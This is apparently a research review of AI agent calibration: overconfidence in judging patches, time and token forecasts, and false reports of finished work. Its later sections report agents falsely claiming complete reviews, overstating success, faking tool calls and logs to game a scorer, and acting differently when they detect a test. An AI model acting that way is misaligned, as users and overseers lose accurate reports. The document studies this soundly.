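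- **The prompt.** Kaddour and colleagues told the judge to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that good calibration was essential, and asked about its chances with the tool uses it had left, which directs attention to the end of the run.
- **The models.** Sonnet and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions under the same prompt, so the model matters. The two experiments had no model in common.
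- **The tasks.** More runs succeed on an easier benchmark, so more of them will look promising as they go on.

Later work suggests that who is judging can't be the whole explanation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of their own research tasks, most of which involved finding obscure facts on the web. Although the models were judging their own work, their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, still above the 31% success rate.

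They also became much better at recognising failure. The AUROC of their stated confidence rose from about 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end. The researchers attribute the change to agents switching their line of search. An agent's confidence in a line it later drops is a poor predictor of whether its final answer is right, and agents switched at least once in 87% of the runs on one benchmark.

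On Terminal-Bench, where agents work from a command line, three of the models reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, much better than the patch reviewers' 0.51 to 0.58. Agents in this study could see the whole run, including the output of their own commands, which may explain some of the difference. A model can also get a high AUROC across many tasks by identifying which tasks are hard. Cuadron and Gupta prevented this by pairing right and wrong solutions to the same request, and their best reviewer judged both solutions correctly in only 19% of pairs. An agent may therefore be able to identify tasks it will probably fail without being able to tell whether a particular solution works.

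### When the hidden tests are wrong

In all the coding experiments, a patch counts as successful if it passes tests that the agent never sees. In SWE-bench, these tests come from the developers' original fix, and some of them check for details that the task description never mentions. For example, one task is to stop a date-selection tool from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but a fix passes only if it returns the exact text "0-0-0". A reviewer that approved a different working fix would be right about the code, but its confidence would be counted as misplaced.

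Overly strict tests, which can fail a correct fix, are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the main reasons. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked only for overly strict tests. They had two models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail. This method caught 89% of the tasks already known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound. It flagged 35% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

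These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the overconfidence comes from the tests. Suppose that agents write correct patches equally often for flagged and unflagged tasks, and that the tests on flagged tasks accept a share r of the correct ones. Then

measured success = true success × (0.65 + 0.35r).

On SWE-bench Verified, the best 30 systems passed 31% of flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. If strict tests caused the whole difference, r would be 31/88, or about 0.35. The table applies this value to the estimates made after the work, and also shows the extreme case in which the flagged tests reject every correct patch.

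| Model | Overconfidence as measured (points) | If r is 0.35 | If r is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 49 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 | 26 | 19 |

Strict tests might therefore explain about a quarter of the overconfidence for GPT and Claude, and about an eighth for Gemini. Even in the extreme case, at least 19 points of overconfidence remain. The middle column probably overstates the effect of strict tests, because flagged tasks also tend to be harder. The estimate is still rough, since the 100 tasks may have included a larger or smaller share of faulty ones than the whole benchmark, and agents could be better at the flagged tasks than the calculation assumes.

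Wrong grades also make reviewers look worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, but not enough to explain the results. In the extreme case, about 19 of the 65 GPT patches graded as failures would actually be correct. A perfect reviewer would then score an AUROC of about 0.85, well above GPT's 0.58.

Tests can also be too weak and pass bad patches, which hides overconfidence. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed. If the same share of GPT's successes on SWE-bench Pro were wrong, its success rate would be 28% instead of 35%. But stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS researchers found new tests tied too closely to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them before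 the main evaluation.

The same objection applies to Barkan and colleagues' third experiment. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the strict tests and regraded old patches, the success rates of the best 30 systems rose by 7 to 12 points. They treat these gains as upper limits because a loosened test can accept a wrong patch.

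OpenAI also found that models could recall some of the original fixes from training. This recall raises success rates, so it may make models look less overconfident than they would be on new work. Neither problem explains why the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, because the same tests decided the outcome whether they gave their estimates at the first step or the last.

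## Estimating how long a task will take

The planning fallacy is best known from people's predictions of how long tasks will take. A model that had simply copied this bias would expect to finish its own tasks sooner than it does. Most recent agents instead overestimate how long they will take. This is evidence against a simple copy of the human bias, but a model can overestimate its time without being pessimistic about the work.

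### Forecasts on 222 tasks

The largest set of forecasts comes from *AgentTime*, which covers 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to replicating research papers. The researchers gave three agents the description of each task and asked how many minutes they would need. Each agent did the task in a separate session, with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical miss in either direction |
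|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

A forecast of double the actual time and one of half the actual time cancel out in the column of ratios, but each counts as a miss by a factor of two in the last column. Astra's forecasts were too high by a factor of 1.4 overall, but a typical one was off by a factor of 2.9, so many were far too low.

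All three agents had the same median forecast, which might suggest that they gave a stock answer. A forecaster who says "15 minutes" every time will overestimate short tasks, and so will one who knows how tasks differ but always doubles the true time. To tell these apart, the researchers fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time).

The slope β shows how forecasts scale with the length of the task. A slope of 1 means that a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, even if every forecast is too high, while a slope of 0 means that every task gets the same forecast. The slope was 0.89 for Sol and Fable, whose forecasts grew about 8 times as long for a task ten times as long, and 1.12 for Astra, whose forecasts grew about 13 times as long. The agents therefore adjusted their forecasts to the length of the task, and Sol's error was mostly a steady threefold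 overestimate.

Two older models did tend to give similar estimates whatever the task. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from scratch. They estimated at the start of each run how long it would take. The slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19. Opus's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to its average run of 85, but mainly because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. On runs of under 25 minutes, Opus's forecasts were as inflated as GPT-5.5's.

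Forecasts can be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose a task takes an agent 5 minutes nine times out of ten, but 60 minutes when something goes wrong. The average is 10.5 minutes, so a forecast of the average will be too high 90% of the time. The question in the experiment called for one number but didn't specify whether it should be an average or a median. Some of Astra's and Fable's modest overestimates could arise this way, though Sol's threefold overestimate would need a much more lopsided spread of running times. Asking for the time by which the agent is 50% likely to have finished would show whether this explains the overestimates.

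The tasks were also short, with a median that took an agent 6 to 13 minutes, while the students whom Buehler, Griffin and Ross studied were predicting work that took days or weeks. People don't reliably underestimate tasks that take minutes. *AgentTime* cites Vierordt's law, an 1868 finding that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. The law describes how people judge durations, and predictions of future work may not follow it exactly. Still, an agent that overestimates a six-minute job may be erring in the same direction as a person would.

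If the fitted lines held for longer tasks, Fable's overestimate would disappear at a little over two hours, about 11 times the length of its typical task, and it would underestimate anything longer. Astra's overestimates would grow with task length. Neither slope is precise enough to extrapolate with confidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about how these agents would forecast a job lasting several days.

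### Knowing about time without a clock

The overestimates were larger in an experiment on tasks that take seconds. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku, fixing a bug or summarising a document. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need, and a timer ran from the request to the end of the response. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both tended to give longer estimates for tasks that took longer, with correlations of 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o.

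Two small open models underestimated the time instead. The median ratio of estimated to actual time was 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B, and neither model's estimates correlated significantly with the actual times.

Garikaparthi proposes that models are trained on text about how long tasks take people but cannot observe their own speed, which depends on equipment they have no information about. The paper gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a commercial service and 20 seconds on a home computer. A model could therefore predict its output exactly and still be wrong about the time by a factor of five.

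This also means that whether a model overestimates or underestimates can depend on the hardware it runs on. OLMo ran on the researcher's own hardware. On a machine twice as fast, the same estimates would have given a median ratio of 1.1 instead of 0.55, a mild overestimate instead of an underestimate. The two open models' low estimates are therefore poor evidence of optimism.

Other results support the proposed cause. GPT-5's median overestimate was 7.8 times at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer running times, which came closer to the model's human-scale estimates. When asked how long a completed run had taken, agents in *AgentTime* worked out the time from clues in the record. Sol was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.07, but after the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, its error rose to 5.4, and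 Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6.

Models' time estimates may partly reflect their own speed, however. Garikaparthi also ran Qwen with a reasoning mode that made it write three to five times as much. If its estimates had stayed the same, the median ratio should have fallen from 0.78 to between 0.16 and 0.26. It fell only to 0.59, so the estimates must have risen considerably, although Garikaparthi concluded that they did not account for the extra time. *AgentTime* suggests that newer agents might learn typical durations from timestamps in their training data, but its experiments don't test this.

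The models also seem to judge time partly by how hard a task looks. When shown random pairs of tasks, they almost always identified the one that would take longer. Garikaparthi then chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pairs were chosen so that judging by difficulty would give the wrong answer, and some of the time differences were tiny, such as 9.4 versus 10.1 seconds.

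Feedback on a past error may have helped a little. Garikaparthi had GPT-5 estimate and complete five tasks, told it how far off one estimate had been, and gave it five new tasks. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but because the tasks were different, the feedback may not explain the whole drop.

GPT-4o did show something like the planning fallacy on three of six longer jobs with tools, such as building a web page, where its estimates were too low. Those three runs and one other ended after about ten minutes, probably because of a time limit. Like the students' plans, GPT-4o's estimates may have left out the chance of getting stuck, but these are only three runs by a model that was already old. It finished the other two jobs within seconds and overestimated both. GPT-5 finished each of the six jobs in about a minute and overestimated by 6 to 26 times.

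### Copying durations and copying bias

A language model can inherit human time estimates in two senses. Suppose a job takes people 60 minutes, people usually predict 40, and an agent needs 10.

- An agent that has learned how long the job takes people will forecast 60 minutes for itself.
- An agent that has learned from people's predictions will forecast 40 minutes.
- An agent that knows its own speed but has picked up the habit of expecting to finish in two-thirds of the true time will forecast about 7 minutes.

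Only the last agent underestimates how long it will take. The second agent learned from text full of the planning fallacy, yet its forecast of its own time is four times too high. Overestimates like those in *AgentTime* are therefore evidence that models don't habitually underestimate their own time, but they can't show whether a model learned durations from records or from optimistic plans.

In practice, models give shorter time estimates for themselves than for human professionals. In another preliminary study for *AgentTime*, the researchers varied one phrase in the question to ask how long the task would take "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. Across 4,100 sessions, Claude Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. Small wording changes, such as "finish" instead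 of "complete", shifted the estimates by about 10% or less.

The gap grew with the size of the task. On short tasks, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person, while on long ones they predicted they would be about ten times faster. This fits Garikaparthi's explanation fairly well, since a model that gives human durations for short tasks will greatly overestimate jobs it can finish in seconds. At the other extreme, Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, would take the model 8 hours and a person 4,000.

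Both models also expected to be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent". That could be a mild form of the human tendency to rate oneself above others, or it could come from text about older, less capable AI.

### Counting tokens instead of minutes

How long a task takes depends on how much work it involves and how fast the agent works. A model could be too optimistic about the amount of work and still make a time forecast that looks cautious, if it also believed that it works much more slowly than it does. For example, a model that expects half as many steps as it will need, each taking four times as long as it really does, will overestimate the total time by a factor of two.

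Token forecasts avoid the problem of speed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on 500 software fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The models could inspect the code and run commands before answering. All eight systematically underestimated their token use. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens.

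The underestimates were largest for input tokens, the text a model reads, and part of the reason may be arithmetic rather than hope. An agent rereads its whole history at every step. If each of n steps adds a tokens to the history, the total read is

a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1)/2.

If an agent takes 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the finished history is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 2.55 million tokens because it rereads the history at each step. A model that counted the history only once would underestimate the tokens read by a factor of about 25, even if its plan were realistic.

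That can't explain why models also underestimated output tokens, the text they write, because these don't build up in the same way. An agent that leaves failed attempts out of its plan would underestimate them. Bai and colleagues found that when an agent did the same task several times, it repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more in its expensive runs. These repetitions are like the interruptions that people leave out of their plans.

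The result is the best evidence so far that models underestimate how many tokens their own work will take. It isn't good evidence that they learned to do so from people, who seldom write about how many tokens a job takes. A model with little idea of the right scale could err in either direction, but all eight models underestimated. They also did so when the prompt contained no worked example, so a misleading example didn't cause the underestimates.

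### Estimates for human projects

When a model estimates how long people will take, its own speed no longer matters. Human text also contains many such estimates, including many that turned out too low, so optimism inherited from that text should be easiest to see here.

The 2024 paper *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* included an early test of the planning fallacy in 20 models. Each model played a manager and chose what percentage of the available time to allocate to a project, in steps of ten points. A second version of the prompt added that similar projects had overrun by a given percentage. The researchers counted a model as showing the fallacy if it adjusted its answer too little. Averaged across the models, the bias ranked 26th of the 30 tested.

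The test captured an important part of the planning fallacy by measuring how models react to a record of overruns, but it used no real completion times because the researchers considered using them infeasible. A model that had already allowed for delays in its first estimate would have no reason to change it, so it would look biased. A model could also pass by raising its estimate whenever it saw a warning, even if the new estimate was no more realistic. The models tested are now two years old.

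A better test compares estimates with recorded hours. In November 2025, Anthropic published one as part of a study of how much time its models save people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how long human developers had taken on 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, based only on each task's title and description. Anthropic could compare these estimates with the developers' own estimates and recorded hours.

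Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers, who knew the code. The rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Showing Claude ten examples with their recorded times did not improve its ranking. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and Anthropic reports that overall it was more prone to overestimate. A model that had absorbed developers' optimism should have been more prone to underestimate.

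The low estimates for long tasks look like the planning fallacy, but an unbiased forecaster with little information would make them too. A title seldom reveals which bug will take a week, so the sensible forecast for every task lies close to the average. If a forecaster makes the best use of what it knows, the slope of its forecasts against the actual times, on a log scale, equals the square of their correlation. Claude's correlation on that scale was 0.46, which gives a slope of

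0.46² ≈ 0.21.

Even an ideal forecaster with that much information would therefore forecast only 1.6 times as long for a task that took ten times as long. The same calculation gives 2.8 times for the developers, whose correlation was 0.67. The difference is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude's estimates varied much less with task length than the developers' did.

Agreement between models and people is less informative. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared a model's estimates of how long tasks would take unaided people with 34 estimates by its staff. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's, with a correlation of 0.83 on a log scale. METR notes that this is higher than the developers' 0.67, but the developers were predicting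 recorded hours, while the model's estimates were compared with other people's guesses. If the staff were too optimistic about how fast they could work, a model that agreed with them perfectly would be too optimistic as well.

Much of the other research on software effort can't settle the question because it doesn't measure time. For example, *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) has models predict story points, a unit that programming teams use to compare the effort of different tasks. Each project has its own scale, so a model that predicts the points accurately might still underestimate the hours.

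The tasks in Anthropic's comparison could be used for a stronger test, because they have both developers' estimates and recorded times. Researchers could calculate how much the developers and the model each underestimated or overestimated the same tasks, then show the model the developers' estimates to see whether it corrects their errors or shifts its own estimates towards theirs. Larger projects, such as railways and software systems that take years, would matter most, since their published plans are a likely source of any optimism the model has learned. The model would have to forecast projects that finished after its training ended.

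## Reports of success at the end of a task

An agent that writes "done" at the end of a task doesn't indicate how sure it was. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives each of its solutions an 80% chance of working and reports every one as done, a fifth of its reports will be false even though it didn't overestimate its chances of success.

A false report can also be a sincere mistake, in which the agent believes that unfinished work is finished. Or the agent may have lost the record of what it did, for example because a long session exceeded its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Or training may have rewarded it for appearing to succeed, so that it reports success regardless of what it would estimate if asked. Only a sincere mistake can be optimism, and only if agents mistake failure for success more often than the reverse.

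Whether optimism is a natural explanation for a false report also depends on what the report is about. An agent has to judge whether a patch works, and even reviewing agents with no work of their own to present rated patches far too highly. Optimism is a less natural explanation when an agent falsely claims to have opened a file, because that is a matter of record.

### Counting the files an agent opened

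Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested claims about what agents had read. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each asking for a short written verdict on a collection of files:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
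- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan for a software team (519 files)

The prompts also included a request for agents to report how they had scoped the review. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

To find out which files an agent had opened, the researchers searched the output of its tools for lines that appear in only one file. A file counted as opened if one such line turned up, whether in search results or in text read by a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent can start). Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

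A language model then compared the final report of each incomplete run with the list of unopened files.

| Final report | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4%. Only the first group overclaims in the sense used here, because a report that doesn't mention a gap doesn't contradict the log. A brief on a company's main security risks also doesn't obviously require opening every file, though failing to mention the gap is harder to excuse when the prompt asked about scope.

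The choice of measure changes which models look worst. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate, at 59%, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%. But all of Opus 5's misleading reports were explicit false claims, which it made slightly more often than GPT-5.6-luna (59% against 56%). Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims in 10% of its incomplete runs, but failed to mention the unfinished work in 66%.

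In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Checking the report against the log shows that it is false, whatever the agent believed, but not why the agent made it. The benchmark therefore can't determine whether the agent was deceptive, mistaken or simply writing the kind of sentence that usually ends a review.

The results offer some clues about why agents claimed a complete review when they hadn't read everything. Losing the record of what they had read is not a good general explanation, because each collection fitted within the context window of every proprietary model, and the largest filled 76% of the smallest window. Opus 5 and the GPT models never used subagents in the main test, so they can't have been repeating a subagent's mistake. A miscount could explain a report that overlooks two files, but it doesn't fit well with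 the fact that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Some false claims may be sincere. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. An agent could likewise describe the review a task normally involves instead of the one it carried out.

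The rates apply to long and tedious reviews. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They did most of this testing on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### The defects that agents missed

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. The table shows how often the final report did not mention a defect.

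| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Did not mention the gap | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot.

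Readers know where to look for problems when a report admits what an agent left unchecked. But according to one Opus 5 report on the payments service, the agent had read all 221 files and not just a sample. The agent had left 46 unopened, including the one with the only defect it missed.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The paper concludes that subagents don't improve honesty. However, the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because many more reviews were complete. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been harder to report accurately, since a main agent may see only a summary of what its subagents read, which makes missing information a more plausible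 explanation here.

### False reports in everyday programming

Most false reports in everyday programming concern whether the work succeeded. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) searched SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, for cases in which a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 claims from 258 cases, and a few claims fell into more than one category.

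| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Presenting a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Calling a new version healthy because the old one had passed a check |

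In one case of overstated success, an agent rebuilt a plugin to stop it from hanging at startup. The agent tested the plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to connect to, and the plugin loaded in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it still hung when the user tried it.

This is much closer to the planning fallacy than a false claim to have read 240 proofs is. The test was real and its result was encouraging, but the agent overlooked what the test didn't cover. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims of this kind, in which an agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that everything worked. In another 110, the agent claimed the work was complete when a required part was missing.

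The true share of overstated success may be below 69.3%, because the cases depend on what users notice. A user who is told that a program no longer hangs can find out otherwise by restarting it, but may never discover that an explanation was wrong.

To measure how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 435 reports, whether or not users had challenged them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. These claims included wrong counts and unsupported explanations as well as overstated success. The developers had all agreed to share their logs and were working in public repositories, so the rate may be different in companies.

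Neither study counts underclaims, such as reporting a gap that doesn't exist or saying that a working fix failed. An agent that was merely careless would sometimes make these mistakes. Smyth and colleagues classified the 366 complete runs automatically, without checking whether any of the reports understated what the agent had read. If underclaims were nearly as common as overclaims under similar conditions, carelessness would explain the overclaims better than optimism or training would.

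### Are false reports becoming rarer?

Developers now track the problem under several names. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (reports published with new models) for Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in GPT-5.6's coding traffic. They also cite a May 2026 report in which METR describes agents fabricating accomplishments and finds more cheating on harder tasks.

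Tracking the problem has not eliminated it. Fable 5, one of the Claude 5 models, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 OverclaimBench runs. Smyth and colleagues also found no sign that, when a review was incomplete, more capable Claude or GPT models were less misleading than weaker ones in the same family. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but this finding is about how it responds to instructions to assert false claims, not how it reports finished work.

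Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, so rates measured in tests could understate false reports in ordinary use. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

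There is little evidence that inaccurate reports of success have become less common. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still includes advice for when the model stops before the work is done. In an earlier analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, from which Yang and colleagues drew their cases, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the problems found, and their share had grown over time. They could have become more common, or other problems could have declined faster. Repeating an independent test on successive models would show whether inaccurate reports have declined, but no one seems to have published such a test.

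### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that training has taught models to seek apparent success. He draws mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large tasks that are hard to check. The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts, especially those where it wasn't immediately clear whether the work was complete. He guesses that training rewarded models for leaving out parts where they might clearly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. He suspects that the behavior comes from a collection of habits that happened to score well in training, rather than from a deliberate plan.

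A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of complete work, unless it detects that the report is false, in which case it gives 0. An honest report of partial work earns h points. If the grader catches a share q of false reports, a false report earns 1 − q on average, so training favours it over an honest one whenever

q < 1 − h.

If honest partial work earns 0.3 points, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false reports for honesty to score higher on average. This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or tone, although reward models' preference for confident wording could add to the incentive to report success falsely.

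Smyth and colleagues describe another route to false reports, in which training never rewards them. If the training tasks are easy enough that agents always do the work they report, an agent that has learned to do the work and one that has learned to report it as done will earn the same reward. They will behave differently only when the work becomes tedious. Developers could check which route is responsible by searching their training logs for false reports that earned a high reward.

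The best evidence that rewards are a cause of false reports of success comes from OpenAI, which can inspect its own training. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. But o3 is an old model, and the explanation may not apply to newer ones.

METR found a more extreme example when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their logs and experimented with altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Faking a log is deliberate rather than an optimistic mistake, but these agents were trying to game a test, so their behaviour is weak evidence about why an ordinary coding agent wrongly reports success.

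Greenblatt acknowledges it is often unclear whether a particular failure comes from bad incentives or limited ability. In April 2026, he gave a roughly 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He expected it to persist on work so hard to check that even experts often disagree about it. If he is right about the cause, false reports should be most common where the work is hardest for graders to check. But sincere mistakes should be common there too, because such work is often hard for the agent to check.

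### Separating a false report from a sincere mistake

Greenblatt writes in his essay that when he asked a model, after a false report of success, whether it had completed the full instructions, its immediate answer was typically no. The model evidently still had access to the record of its work, which counts against the explanation that the false report came from losing that record.

If a model reports success but says "no" when asked whether it finished the task, that doesn't show that it had the omission in mind when it wrote the report. The question may have made it check for the first time, or suggested that something was wrong. Greenblatt noticed that a model asked to look for issues sometimes assumed that there must be one. Asking the same question after tasks that the model had completed would show how often it wrongly says "no". The cases from SWE-chat can't show this, because the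 researchers included only those in which the agent admitted a problem.

A better test would copy an agent's session at the end of the work, so that every copy has the same log. One copy would write its report as usual, then state the probability that the report was true, in an exchange it understood to be private and to have no effect on its score. Before writing their reports, a second copy would be told that a program would check the report against the log, and a third would be given a list of the files it had opened. The table shows what each explanation predicts for false claims about reading files.

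| Source of the false report | Private probability that it is true | Effect of announcing a check | Effect of the list of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | High | Small, unless the agent rereads its log | Corrects the claim |
| Lost record | Uncertain | Small, unless the agent can recover the record | Corrects the claim |
| Training to appear successful | Low | Fewer false claims | May leave the claim unchanged |

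A list of files would not help with claims that code works. The most informative result would be the probability of success that the model gives privately. A low probability after a confident "done" would be strong evidence against optimism. A high probability would be weaker evidence for optimism, because training could inflate private estimates along with public reports.

Comparing true and false reports would reduce that problem. Suppose an agent reports success on 100 tasks and is right about 60 of them. If its private estimates of success average 90% for both the true and the false reports, they don't distinguish its successes from its failures, and the false reports could well be sincere. If they average 85% for the true reports and 30% for the false ones, the agent reported success on many tasks that it estimated it had probably failed.

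## What reduces the overestimate

An agent's estimates of success can be too high on average, and they can also fail to distinguish work that succeeds from work that fails. A record of past results is enough to correct the first problem. The second is harder to correct because adjusting the estimates cannot add information about which work will succeed.

### Lowering every estimate

Platt scaling is a standard way to correct a forecaster's probabilities. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 90% has odds of 9 and 50% has odds of 1. The formula is

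log(adjusted odds) = a × log(stated odds) + b,

where a and b are the values that make the adjusted probabilities fit past outcomes best. Suppose the best fit is a = 0.5 and b = −1.1. For the odds themselves, this means taking the square root and dividing by 3. A stated 90% has odds of 9, which become 3 and then 1, so the adjusted probability is 50%. The same steps turn 73% into 35%, and 50% into 25%.

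Raising the temperature largely corrected the probabilities that one of Anthropic's early models gave on exam questions. This method is similar to Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. It pulls estimates towards 50% but never past it, so it couldn't lower an estimate of 73% to 35%.

As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If the estimates contain no information about which patches work, the best fit sets a to zero and gives every patch the agent's overall success rate. The resulting estimates are perfectly calibrated but still don't distinguish good patches from bad ones.

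Suppose 35 of 100 patches work, and a working patch saves $100 while a broken one costs $100. If the agent gives every patch a 35% chance of working, its user can accept them all and lose $3,000, or reject them all and lose 35 good patches. A second agent gives 40 of the patches a 65% chance, and 26 of them work. It gives the other 60 a 15% chance, and 9 of them work. This agent is also calibrated and has the same average estimate of 35%, but accepting only the 40 higher-rated patches saves the user a net $1,200.

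Platt scaling may also fail to remove optimism from a set of forecasts that mixes good and bad outcomes. An optimistic model overestimates the chance of peace deals and underestimates the chance of market crashes, so the two need opposite corrections, and a single curve fitted to both might change very little. Fitting separate curves would solve this, but someone would first have to label each outcome as good or bad.

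### A correction that depends on the question

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, built a correction that can differ from one question to the next. A small language model of about a billion parameters reads a forecasting question and another model's forecast. It then produces a spread of possible probabilities, built from beta distributions. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average serves as the corrected forecast:

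corrected forecast = α / (α + β).

Parameters of 3 and 2 give an average of 60%, as do 30 and 20, but the standard deviation is 20 points for the first pair and 7 for the second. The model can't easily learn from outcomes alone which pair to choose, because each event has only one outcome and both pairs predict it equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the model on human forecasts, using the disagreement between forecasters on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket, a betting market.

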